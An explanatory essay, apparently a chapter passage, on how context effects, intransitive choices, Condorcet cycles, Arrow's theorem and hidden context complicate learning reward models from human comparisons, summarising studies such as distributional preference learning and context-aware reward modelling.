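If people judge options by comparing them, then adding another option to the set should also affect their choices. Standard models rule this out because they satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the relative odds of choosing A or B do not depend on what else is available. The usual extension of Bradley-Terry to larger sets makes the probability of choosing each option proportional to exp(r), where r is its score, so the odds of A against B are always exp(r(A) − r(B)).

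Three well-known effects violate this condition:

- The decoy effect: adding an option that is clearly worse than B, but not clearly worse than A, makes people more likely to choose B.
- The compromise effect: adding an extreme option makes people more likely to choose the one that is now in the middle.
- The similarity effect: adding an option similar to B takes more of B's share than of A's.

De Peuter and colleagues illustrate the decoy effect with hypothetical numbers. When a trip to Paris and a trip to London both include free coffee, 70% choose Paris and 30% choose London. Adding a London trip without coffee raises the share choosing London with coffee to 40%.

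The similarity effect can be much larger. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with made-up market shares for soft drinks. Half the customers want a cola, and nearly all of those prefer Pepsi to Coke. When Coke and 7-Up are the only two drinks, each has 50% of the market. Adding Pepsi reduces Coke's share to 1% and leaves 7-Up's at 50%.

The decoy effect is better evidence than the soft drink shares that weights depend on context. Two groups of customers with fixed rankings, one that likes colas and one that doesn't, are enough to explain the soft drink shares. But under a fixed ranking, a new option can take first place from an old one but can't move an old one into first place, so no mixture of fixed rankings can explain the rise in London's share from 30% to 40%. De Peuter and colleagues note that researchers have observed such reversals within individuals as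 well as in group averages.

Tversky and Itamar Simonson proposed a model in 1993 that covers both decoys and compromises. The value of an option x in a choice set S is its ordinary weighted score plus a bonus for how well it compares with the other options:

V(x, S) = Σᵢ βᵢvᵢ(xᵢ) + θ Σ R(x, y), summed over the other options y in S

Here βᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and θ controls how much the comparisons matter. R(x, y) is the relative advantage of x over y, which is x's total advantages divided by the sum of its advantages and disadvantages. Larger disadvantages count disproportionately more. Earlier experience can also shift the weights βᵢ, so a person who has just looked at expensive hotels may judge the next price differently.

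Suppose that disadvantages are squared, and that one hotel scores 3 for price and 1 for quality while another scores 1 and 3. Each has an advantage of 2 and a disadvantage that counts as 4, so each gets a relative advantage of 2/(2 + 4), or one third, and they tie. Now add a decoy that scores 2 for price and 1 for quality. The first hotel has no disadvantage relative to the decoy, so it gains 1 point. The second is better than the decoy by 2 on quality but worse by 1 on price, so it gains only two thirds of a point. The decoy therefore breaks the tie in favour of the first hotel.

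The same formula produces a compromise effect. If the added hotel scores 2 for both price and quality, all three hotels have the same ordinary score. But the middle hotel is never more than one point worse than another on either attribute, so its comparison bonus is 1, compared with 0.83 for each of the extreme hotels.

The formula also produces a cycle when applied to the three chatbot replies. A's advantage of 2 over B outweighs its two small disadvantages, so A's relative advantage is one half and B's is one third. B beats C and C beats A in the same way. When all three appear together, they tie. Decoy effects and preference cycles can therefore come from the same way of comparing options, even though decoy effects involve three options at a time and cycles need only pairwise comparisons.

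### Learning the effects from data

Zhang and colleagues provide a convenient notation for any context effect. The utility of option j in a set S is

u(j, S) = v(j) + Σ v(j; k) + Σ v(j; k, l) + …

The first term is j's value on its own, the first sum gives the effect of each other option k, and the second gives the joint effect of each pair of other options. The effect v(j; k) is positive when k is a decoy that favours j and negative when k is a similar rival. The joint effect v(j; k, l) is positive when k and l are extremes that make j a compromise. With only two options, A's lead over B is v(A) − v(B) + v(A; B) − v(B; A). Swapping A and B reverses the sign of this lead, so it is another skew-symmetric function of a pair, and it can represent a cycle.

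The number of possible interaction terms grows exponentially with the size of the choice set. Zhang and colleagues' neural network, DeepHalo, limits this number through its depth. In the basic version, each layer combines a summary of the whole choice set with the features of each option, and allows interactions with one more option than the layer before. A developer who wants only single and pairwise influences can therefore stop at two layers.

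A model with only those influences seems to be enough for some real data. On a survey of how people in San Francisco travel to the shops, its average training loss was 1.5339, compared with 1.5331 for a version with every possible interaction and 1.7281 for the standard model without context effects.

Larger datasets with detailed features show how much of the gain actually comes from context. Lower test loss is better:

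| Dataset | Simple score, no context | Best flexible score, no context | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|
| London travel choices | 0.864 | 0.683 | 0.643 |
| Expedia hotel bookings | 2.624 | 2.576 | 2.526 |

Without context effects, a model could achieve more than four fifths of DeepHalo's improvement over the simplest model for London travel, and about half for hotel bookings. Context helps in both cases, but comparing DeepHalo only with the simplest model would greatly overstate how much.

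De Peuter and colleagues build an explanation of the effects into their model instead of leaving the network to discover them. They assume that people have stable preferences but can't measure them precisely. A person gets a noisy impression of how good each option is, along with rough comparisons on each attribute (better, worse or about the same), and picks the option with the highest expected utility given both. The London trip with coffee is clearly at least as good as the one without it on every attribute, which is evidence of its value. Paris has no such comparison in its favour. A person who is uncertain about the options' value can therefore sensibly choose London more often without any change in their underlying preferences.

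The exact calculation is too slow for preference learning, so a model called CRCS replaces it with two neural networks trained on many simulations of such choices. One network estimates the expected utilities and the other predicts the choice. The main competitor to CRCS is the linear context logit, in which the weight of each attribute shifts with the average attributes of the options being compared. A combined model, LC-CRCS, includes both mechanisms. The table gives the total loss on unseen choices.

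| Choices | Bradley-Terry | Bower and Balzano | Linear context logit | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Legislative districts | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars | 7,414 | 7,416 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Rental properties | 103,669 | 103,711 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The best context model cuts the loss by 2% to 6%. The hotel and property studies used options chosen to provoke context effects, so ordinary choices might show smaller effects. The district data are more relevant to chatbot training because they consist of pairwise comparisons. On those data, the combined model cuts the loss by about 5%.

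The difference was much larger when De Peuter and colleagues compared the models' inferred utilities for the districts with rankings that other participants had given separately. Kendall's tau was 0.16 for Bradley-Terry and 0.62 for CRCS. A model that predicts choices only slightly better can thus infer very different preferences. Part of this gap may be due to extra information, since the researchers also gave CRCS prior assumptions about its noise settings.

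*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) also starts from psychology but deliberately keeps the choices transitive. Its model of decisions about who should receive a donated kidney first edits each patient's features, for instance by reducing the number of dependents to whether the patient has any. It then adds up the edited features and compares the totals. How it edits one feature can depend on the patient's other features. For one participant, the years a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents. But the editing never depends on the rival patient, so each patient has a single total and cycles are impossible.

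In two studies, with 15 and 40 participants, a separate model fitted to each person predicted about 90% of unseen choices. Ordinary logistic regression predicted 90% and 89%, so the method's advantage is mainly that its fitted rules are easier to interpret. People can use thresholds and shortcuts without producing cycles in their preferences.

However, the restriction limits which preferences the model can reproduce. One of the team's own simulated decision-makers gives a point to whichever patient would gain more years of life, however small the difference, and one point each for having dependents and for having waited more than six years. Suppose patients X, Y and Z have all waited less than six years. X would gain ten years of life, Y eight and Z six, and only Z has dependents. The simulated decision-maker prefers X to Y 84% of the time but is evenly split between Y and Z and between X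 and Z. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, so the fitted model can't reproduce this simple rule exactly.

### Can these models fit anything?

The most general models, in which weights can change with every pair, can fit any set of choices, so a good fit is no evidence that people compare options in the way the model describes. Gilbert and colleagues prove that their model can reproduce any pattern of pairwise preferences, including the strength of each one. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model with unrestricted context effects can match any choice probabilities by setting each option's utility to the logarithm of its probability.

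A specific rule can be more restrictive than assuming that people rank the options. Tversky's five lotteries, a to e, give ten pairs and 1,024 possible sets of answers, of which 120 are consistent rankings. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified additive difference model in which the preference for the higher prize rises or falls steadily as the lotteries get further apart. The model allows only eight sets of answers. Two are rankings, one that always favours the higher prize and one that always favours the better chance of winning, and the other six are intransitive. For example, if a person's preference switches between lotteries two steps apart and lotteries three steps apart, then a, b and d must form a cycle, but a, b and c must not.

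Ranyard and colleagues also show that a model with a sudden threshold allows the same eight patterns. Researchers therefore can't tell from a cycle alone whether someone ignores small differences or weighs them all. They have to look at how often the person makes each choice.

A fixed rule also predicts choices across different sets of options. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, used this to test lexicographic semiorders by giving people three sets of gambles that shared some prizes and probabilities. A person's choices in two of the sets reveal their thresholds for probability and for the lowest prize, and those thresholds predict their choices in the third. Only one of 136 people had cycles in two sets that the same thresholds could explain.

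They also tested a prediction that does not involve cycles. Suppose one gamble pays $100 or nothing and another pays $35 or $25, and both have the same chance of paying the larger amount. Under a lexicographic semiorder, changing that chance should never change the choice, because it is always the same for both gambles. When the chance is 10%, the first gamble averages $10 and the second $26. When it is 90%, they average $90 and $34. Most participants who faced choices of this kind switched systematically, including the one person with linked cycles.

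This is strong evidence against lexicographic semiorders as a general account of how people choose between gambles. It also counts against additive difference models that treat probability as a separate criterion, because a probability shared by both gambles also adds nothing to their sum. It does not count against regret theory, because that theory multiplies payoffs by probabilities.

Learned models need similar limits. Bower and Balzano's model has one weight per feature and a single number t, however many pairs there are. Gilbert and colleagues search for the simplest set of interactions that fits the data. On some artificial data with random preference strengths, their restricted models scored no more than 0.1, where 1 is a perfect fit. When the data came from a model of the same kind, allowing interactions between two items was enough to score above 0.8. Testing on unseen choices, as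 De Peuter and colleagues do, is a further check, because a model that has only memorised its training pairs should do badly on them.

Most of these safeguards rely on a list of criteria drawn up in advance. Lotteries have stated prizes and probabilities, and hotels have listed prices and ratings, but chatbot replies don't come with measures of accuracy, brevity and warmth on comparable scales. The scales matter a lot in a model like Bower and Balzano's, since measuring length in words instead of pages could make it the biggest difference in every pair. De Peuter and colleagues suggest that their model could be applied to chatbot replies described by a set of features, but point out that this would leave out how annotators read and interpret the text. A model that learned the criteria, their scales and the rule for choosing among the criteria together would regain much of the freedom that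 makes the objection so serious.

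## Cycles as the result of combining several consistent rankings

A group's choices can form a cycle even when every member has a consistent ranking. Suppose three people judge the chatbot replies A, B and C, and each cares about only one criterion.

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | C | B |
| Brevity | B | A | C |
| Warmth | C | B | A |

Two of the three people prefer A to C, two prefer C to B, and two prefer B to A. This is the reverse of the cycle that arises when the largest difference decides each comparison. For example, A beats B under that rule because it leads by two points on accuracy, but B wins the vote because it leads by one point on both brevity and warmth.

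The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and a cycle in majority preferences is now called a Condorcet cycle. The groups don't have to be equal in size. Everyone except the people who judge by accuracy prefers B to A, everyone except those who judge by warmth prefers A to C, and everyone except those who judge by brevity prefers C to B. The cycle therefore occurs as long as each group contains fewer than half of the people. If 45% judge by accuracy, 30% by brevity and 25% by warmth, then 55% prefer B to A, 75% prefer A to C and 70% prefer C to B.

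Those three majorities add up to 200%, the most that consistent rankings can produce, because each ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. If the majorities are equal, none can be larger than two thirds, so a three-way cycle in which each option beats the next 90% of the time must have some other cause. Pooling therefore does limited damage to Bradley-Terry's predictions in a balanced three-way cycle, since at two thirds the log-loss is only 0.057 above the best attainable.

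### Several criteria in one person

In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May applied the same reasoning to individuals. He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. The first beats the second on intelligence and wealth, the second beats the third on intelligence and looks, and the third beats the first on looks and wealth.

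Seventeen students gave this cycle, whereas guessing would produce it in about eight. May proposed that they chose whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria. This amounts to a vote among the criteria. It is also an extreme case of Tversky's additive difference model, one in which a lead of any size on a criterion counts for one point.

A person might instead judge each pair by a single criterion, whichever comes to mind. If all three criteria are equally likely for each comparison, the person prefers A to C two thirds of the time, and likewise C to B and B to A. In a round of three comparisons, all three preferences occur together, forming a cycle, 30% of the time, and the opposite cycle occurs 4% of the time. If the person uses the same criterion for a whole round, that round never contains a cycle, but the win rates over many rounds are the same. Someone who picks the option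 that wins on more criteria could produce the cycle every time, which is impossible with any mixture of rankings.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Condorcet's paradox shows that majority votes on each pair don't always add up to a ranking. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that switching to another voting rule always has a cost. When there are at least three options, no rule for combining individual rankings can meet all of these conditions:

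- It produces a group ranking whatever rankings the individuals have.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B, and not on where anyone places a third option.
- No one person's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow's third condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, concerns how a rule combines people's rankings. Decoy effects violate a different condition of the same name, which concerns what an individual chooses.

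Majority voting meets the last three conditions but fails the first. A reward model meets the first because it always produces a ranking, so if it combines the preferences of people with different rankings, it must violate one of the other three. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

In an example adapted from *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, five annotators rank two replies, X and Y, and a clumsy rewrite of X. Three annotators rank Y first, X second and the rewrite last. The other two rank X first, the rewrite second and Y last. Y beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But X has a higher average win rate, 70% compared with 60% for Y, because all five annotators prefer X to the rewrite. The reward model therefore ranks X first. If developers deleted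 the rewrite, the reward model would rank Y first, even though no annotator had changed their opinion of X or Y.

Language models often generate many versions of the same answer. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that the learned scores can therefore depend on how many near-copies of each answer are in the data.

Arrow stressed that he had proved only that every system can work badly at times, so his theorem does not show that these failures are common. It also covers only rules that use rankings alone and return a ranking. A learner could avoid it by asking people how strongly they feel, or by predicting each pairwise preference without ranking the replies. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out learning from comparisons, but it does mean that a developer who wants one ranking from many people has to choose which condition to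 give up.

### How often majorities form cycles

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, proves two results about majority preferences and reward models. The first is that, if no pair is tied, some set of scores gives the majority's choice the higher score in every pair if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. This holds for scores of any kind, not just Bradley-Terry scores.

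Checking every group of three replies is enough to show whether there is a cycle, because any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

The second result concerns how likely cycles are. In the paper's simulation with three replies, about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings produced a cycle. The paper then proves that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of replies grows. The proof assumes that each reply has a positive weight and that each annotator draws a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining replies in the same way, and so on. If there are at least three annotators and the weights stay within fixed limits, the chance of having no cycle shrinks exponentially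 with the number of replies.

In the simplest case, three annotators with equal weights can rank any three replies in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. Twelve of these produce a cycle, so the chance of a cycle is 5.6% if all 216 are equally likely. Three hundred replies can be split into 100 separate groups of three, whose chances are independent, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or 99.7%. With 30 replies, it is at least about 44%.

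The chance that some reply beats all the others, making it a Condorcet winner, also falls towards zero as the number of replies grows. With three annotators, this chance is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of replies, so quadrupling the replies about halves it.

However, these cycles are weak evidence about disagreement in the wider population. Under the paper's assumptions, the probability that a random annotator prefers A to B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry model, with the logarithm of each weight as its score. If developers asked enough people, the majorities would follow a single ranking, except where two weights were equal. The cycles are mostly sampling noise, which a larger panel would reduce. They appear because the panel stays small while the number of replies grows, and because the limits on the weights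 force many replies to be almost equally good.

Real preferences also have structure that makes cycles rarer. Suppose replies differ only in length, and each person likes a reply less the further it is from their ideal length. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and Duncan Black showed in 1948 that they can't produce a majority cycle. Given a short, a medium and a long reply, nobody ranks the medium one last, but a cycle among three options requires each to be somebody's last choice. The running example meets that requirement because A, B and C each come last on one criterion.

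Agreement about quality also makes cycles less likely. If everyone ranks a correct reply above all the incorrect ones, that reply can't be part of a cycle with them, however much people disagree about the rest. Cycles are also less likely when annotators rank only a few replies, which the paper acknowledges is usually the case. With three replies and three annotators, even completely random rankings rarely produce a cycle.

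Elections give some idea of how often cycles occur in practice. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) counted how many ranked-choice elections had a Condorcet winner.

| Elections | Number | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Australian state and mayoral | 328 | 100% |
| United States | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

Both American exceptions included at least one narrow pairwise margin. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. The cycle in a 2021 Minneapolis council race, with about 10,000 voters, had margins of 225, 73 and 15 votes.

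These figures don't measure cycles exactly. An election with a Condorcet winner can still have a cycle among the losers, and an election can lack a winner because of a tie rather than a cycle. Ties matter a lot in small polls. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), which also treats sports results as elections, 86% of the elections had an option that beat every other. Another 8% had an unbeaten option that tied with at least one other, leaving about 6% with neither. Among rankings of cities, 35% had neither.

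Comparisons of chatbot replies probably resemble the online polls more than the public elections. The polls with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 voters and nine options, while the American elections averaged about 70,000 voters and five candidates. Political candidates also often fall along a left-right spectrum, which makes voters' preferences closer to single-peaked. The rarity of cycles in public elections is therefore only weak evidence that cycles are rare among replies, but it shows that disagreement alone doesn't make them common.

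### Hidden context and the Borda count

Pooling different rankings can cause problems even when it doesn't produce a cycle. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, which criterion they had in mind or even the day of the week. The paper writes a reply's utility as u(a, z), where a is the reply and z is the hidden context, but the reward model has to give each reply one score whatever z is.

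"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that, when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks replies by their Borda count, or average win rate. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed this rule in the eighteenth century as a points system. Each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below them, so with three candidates the first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none.

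The best Bradley-Terry fit ranks replies by their average win rates, given unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each reply any score. In that fit, each reply's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. A higher score also means a higher predicted win rate against every rival, so the order of the scores must match the order of the average win rates. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who found it before Bradley and Terry.

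Borda respects unanimity. If everyone prefers A to B, each person also ranks A above everything they rank below B, so A's average score is higher. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) relies on this to learn behaviour that all annotators favour, even when their other preferences differ.

But under Borda, annotators can gain by lying about their preferences. In the example with the clumsy rewrite, suppose the three annotators who favour Y pretend to prefer the rewrite to X. The average win rates become 60% for Y, 50% for the rewrite and 40% for X, so Y now comes first.

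A developer who pools anonymous comparisons also can't easily replace Borda with another points system, because the pooled data show only what share of people prefer each reply in each pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points by position in a ranking, only Borda and simple rescalings of it can be computed from those shares. An ordinary first-choice election, for example, requires knowing how many people rank each reply first, which can't be worked out from the shares. The developer can still use rules that count majority victories.

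### When Borda contradicts average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which a reward model doesn't even favour the reply that does people the most good on average. Suppose three groups of people get the following utility from replies X, Y and Z.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
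| Average win rate | 60% | 65% | 25% |

X has by far the highest average utility, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the other replies. But the reward model ranks Y first, because Y beats Z 90% of the time while X beats Z only 60%. The majority preferences contain no cycle and rank the replies in the same order as average utility.

A comparison records which reply someone prefers but not by how much, so the first group's large gain from X counts no more than anyone else's small preference for Y over Z. This could seriously harm minorities with strong needs. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot leave out this information, even though it matters a great deal to a few users and only slightly bothers the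 rest.

Borda's answer can be reasonable, since forty percent of people get nothing from X, while everybody gets something from Y. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable replies, which its critics consider a bias towards blandness. Because Borda ignores the strength of preferences, it also limits the influence of people with extreme views. Anyone who uses average utility as the standard has to assume that one person's 10 is comparable to another's 3.

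Even a developer who accepts that standard can't always meet it with comparisons alone. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half of people and −1 to the other half. B is better on average. If B is instead worth 1 to half of people and −3 to the other half, A is better on average. People split evenly between A and B in both cases, so no algorithm could use comparisons to tell the two cases apart, however much data it had.

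Siththaranjan and colleagues prove, however, that under mild conditions preference learning ranks replies by average utility if the hidden context affects each reply's utility independently and in the same way, as in many models of random error. Hidden context does more harm when some replies divide people much more than others do, as X does in the table.

### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL) to detect such replies. The model gives each reply a distribution of possible utilities instead of a single score. A wide distribution suggests that the reply's value depends on something missing from the data.

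In one version, each reply has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability of choosing A over B is

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version, categorical DPL, assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced utility values. Both versions learn from ordinary comparisons, without any labels for the hidden context.

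Only the categorical version can represent cycles, because in the normal version the reply with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Suppose reply A is worth 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B is worth 1, 6 or 8, and C is worth 3, 5 or 7. If the model draws the two utilities independently in each comparison, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each five times out of nine. Drawing them independently is also a weakness, since the same annotator judges both replies and the two utilities may well be related.

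The researchers tested DPL on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Anthropic had collected comparisons in which some annotators chose the more helpful reply and others chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both sets isn't told which instruction the annotator followed. At first the prompts revealed it, because the harmlessness data consisted mostly of attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective.

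They then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B and tested them on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, each with one safe reply and one harmful reply. The jailbreak rate is how often a model gave the harmful reply the higher score. Helpfulness accuracy, measured on a separate set of prompts, is how often a model gave the higher score to the reply that annotators judged more helpful.

| Reward model | Training objective | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
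|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical DPL, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the 1st percentile of a reply's distribution, so it penalises replies that look good under one objective and terrible under the other. Using it reduced failures from about 47 pairs to 25. The normal version reduced the failure rate less, to 20.3%. When the researchers used DPL's mean score instead, it did worse than the standard model, so learning a distribution didn't help by itself.

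DPL also detected hidden context in the combined data. In the version that uses normal distributions, the replies explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data.

This 2023 demonstration was useful but limited. The researchers deliberately made the objective impossible to infer, and they tested how reward models scored existing replies without training a chatbot on those scores. A cautious score can also penalise a reply just because people disagree about it. It would penalise X in the table above, even though X is best on average.

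*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how much average utility can be lost by learning from comparisons. It assumes that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1 and a parameter β that controls how reliably they choose the better reply. If β is 5, someone who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. At that β, if each person makes only one comparison, every method has some population for which it achieves at most about 40% of the best possible average utility. RLHF can do far worse, and when training has to keep the chatbot close to its starting point, the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to what RLHF achieves can grow exponentially with β. Maximal lotteries, a voting rule that can choose among options at random, come close to the best possible guarantee. These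 are worst cases, so they don't show how much utility ordinary users lose.

Other researchers have changed what the model learns. *Differential Voting* (2026) replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with losses that imitate other voting rules. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on a method that learns a small set of reward functions and weights them separately for each annotator. A few comparisons are enough to estimate an annotator's weights. *MiCRo* (2025) combines several Bradley-Terry models in proportions that depend on the prompt. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of decisions about humanitarian aid, does something similar using recorded facts about the context.

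Learning separate rankings is much easier when the data show which answers came from the same person. If half of a group ranks three replies A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone had chosen by tossing a coin. Asking each person about all three pairs would distinguish the two cases, because coin-tossers would produce cycles a quarter of the time and people with fixed rankings never would.

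## Criterion weights that depend on the situation

One person can also have several consistent rankings and use different ones in different situations. Someone may want an accurate answer when checking a drug dose, a short one when reading on a phone, and a warm one after a bad day. Their judgments of which reply is most accurate, shortest or warmest can stay the same while the weight they give each criterion changes. If a dataset doesn't record the situation, this person's choices can look as inconsistent as those of a divided electorate.

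### One ranking in each situation

In a multi-objective model, the value of an option x in a situation s is

u(x, s) = w₁(s)f₁(x) + w₂(s)f₂(x) + … + wₙ(s)fₙ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is option x's score on criterion i, and wᵢ(s) is the weight of that criterion in situation s. An option's scores are the same in every situation. The weights are usually non-negative and add up to one. Combining several scores into one total like this is called linear scalarisation.

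Suppose the most important criterion has a weight of 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each. The three chatbot replies then get these totals:

| Most important criterion | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 | A, C, B |
| Brevity | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 | B, A, C |
| Warmth | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | C, B, A |

These are the same three rankings that produced a Condorcet cycle when they belonged to three different people.

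Within one situation, preferences are transitive. If u(A, s) > u(B, s) and u(B, s) > u(C, s), then u(A, s) > u(C, s), because each option has a single utility in s. But if the three comparisons come from three different situations, the first two don't constrain the third, so the pooled data may contain a cycle.

No choice of weights can produce a cycle among these replies. A beats C if the weight on warmth is below one third, C beats B if the weight on brevity is, and B beats A if the weight on accuracy is. A cycle would need all three weights to be below one third, which is impossible because they add up to one.

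The two-thirds limit on a balanced cycle no longer holds if the mix of situations differs from pair to pair. Suppose people compare A with C only when accuracy matters most, C with B only when warmth does, and B with A only when brevity does. They will then choose A over C, C over B and B over A 100% of the time. Pooled data can therefore show a perfect cycle even when people's preferences are sensible.

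The model is wrong about a person if their choices form a stable cycle within one fully specified situation more often than error would explain. Models in which the weights depend on the pair being compared allow such cycles.

It is hard to decide when a situation is fully specified. A defender of the model could always say that the person's mood or purpose changed between questions. If every comparison can count as a new situation, the model fits any data. Researchers therefore have to fix the person, purpose and instructions before they see the answers. They can also test the model without looking for cycles. If the weights are never negative, a reply that is better on every criterion should win in every situation.

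### Separating the situation from the judgment

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) applied this view to reward models. They note that annotators agree on only about 65% of comparisons, and argue that many questions are ambiguous because they leave out the situation. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor.

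They propose first identifying the situation, which they call the context, and then judging the replies within it. This splits the error into two parts. Let Δ be how much better one reply is than another on average, Δ_z how much better it is in context z, and p(z) the probability of that context given the prompt. A hat marks the model's estimate. Then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z)|Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z||p(z) − p̂(z)|

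The first sum is the error from misjudging the replies within each context, and the second is the error from misjudging how likely each context is.

Suppose a prompt is equally likely to come from someone who cares mostly about accuracy and someone who cares mostly about brevity. Response A beats response B by 1.4 in the first case and loses by 0.7 in the second, so A is better by 0.35 on average. A model that scores both cases correctly but assigns 80% probability to the second will rate A below B by 0.28. The entire error of 0.63 comes from the incorrect probabilities for the two cases.

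Adding detail to the context makes the replies easier to judge but the context harder to infer. If the context includes "the preferred response is A", judging the replies is trivial, but inferring the context is as hard as the original problem. The approach is most useful when a short description, such as a user's profession, is enough to decide many comparisons.

To test the judging step, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of "reasonable preference reversals" (RPR). For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two good replies and two criteria, with each reply better on a different criterion. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first reply covers nutrition and history, which suits a student in a nutrition class. The second covers sales, which suits a student entering a business competition. A model that doesn't know the context can do no better than chance.

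One version of the dataset states the criterion, and another describes a scenario that only implies it. Each has 10,167 prompts for training and 1,000 for testing. In a check of 100 samples, people agreed with the intended answer 97% of the time for the criterion version and 95% for the scenario version.

Pitis and colleagues then trained an existing reward model on about 34,000 comparisons from RPR and a general dataset. The table shows how often several models chose the right reply when given the context. Multifaceted Bench is a separate dataset by other researchers.

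| Model | RPR criteria | RPR scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| Context-aware reward model | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

The RPR scores overstate the model's ability, because the training and test data came from the same process and the researchers designed the comparisons to be easy once the context was known. The gain of 11 percentage points on Multifaceted Bench is better evidence that the model learned a general skill.

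Even the context-aware model did not always follow the context. Without context, it agreed with 77% of the human votes in a sample from Chatbot Arena. The researchers then used the context to tell it to look for bad examples and score poor replies higher. Fully reversing its preferences would have reduced agreement to 23%, but agreement fell only to 52%.

Inferring the context was harder still. Chatbot Arena doesn't record what voters wanted, so the researchers had GPT-4 guess a context from the prompt and the two replies. This raised the context-aware model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which reply the voter had chosen, the context it wrote raised accuracy to 90.9%. That result is too optimistic, since the context could reveal the voter's choice, but the small gain without the vote suggests that it is often hard to tell from a prompt what the person wants.

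A system can learn more about a user's preferences from their earlier choices. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo label the RPR test set while playing five imaginary users with different profiles. The context-aware model correctly predicted 53% of these labels without a profile and 80% with the true one. A profile inferred from two of the user's choices raised accuracy to 64%, and one inferred from 32 choices raised it to 76%. Real people are probably less consistent than a language model playing a role, so these figures may overstate how quickly a system could learn someone's preferences.

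### Knowing the situation but not acting on it

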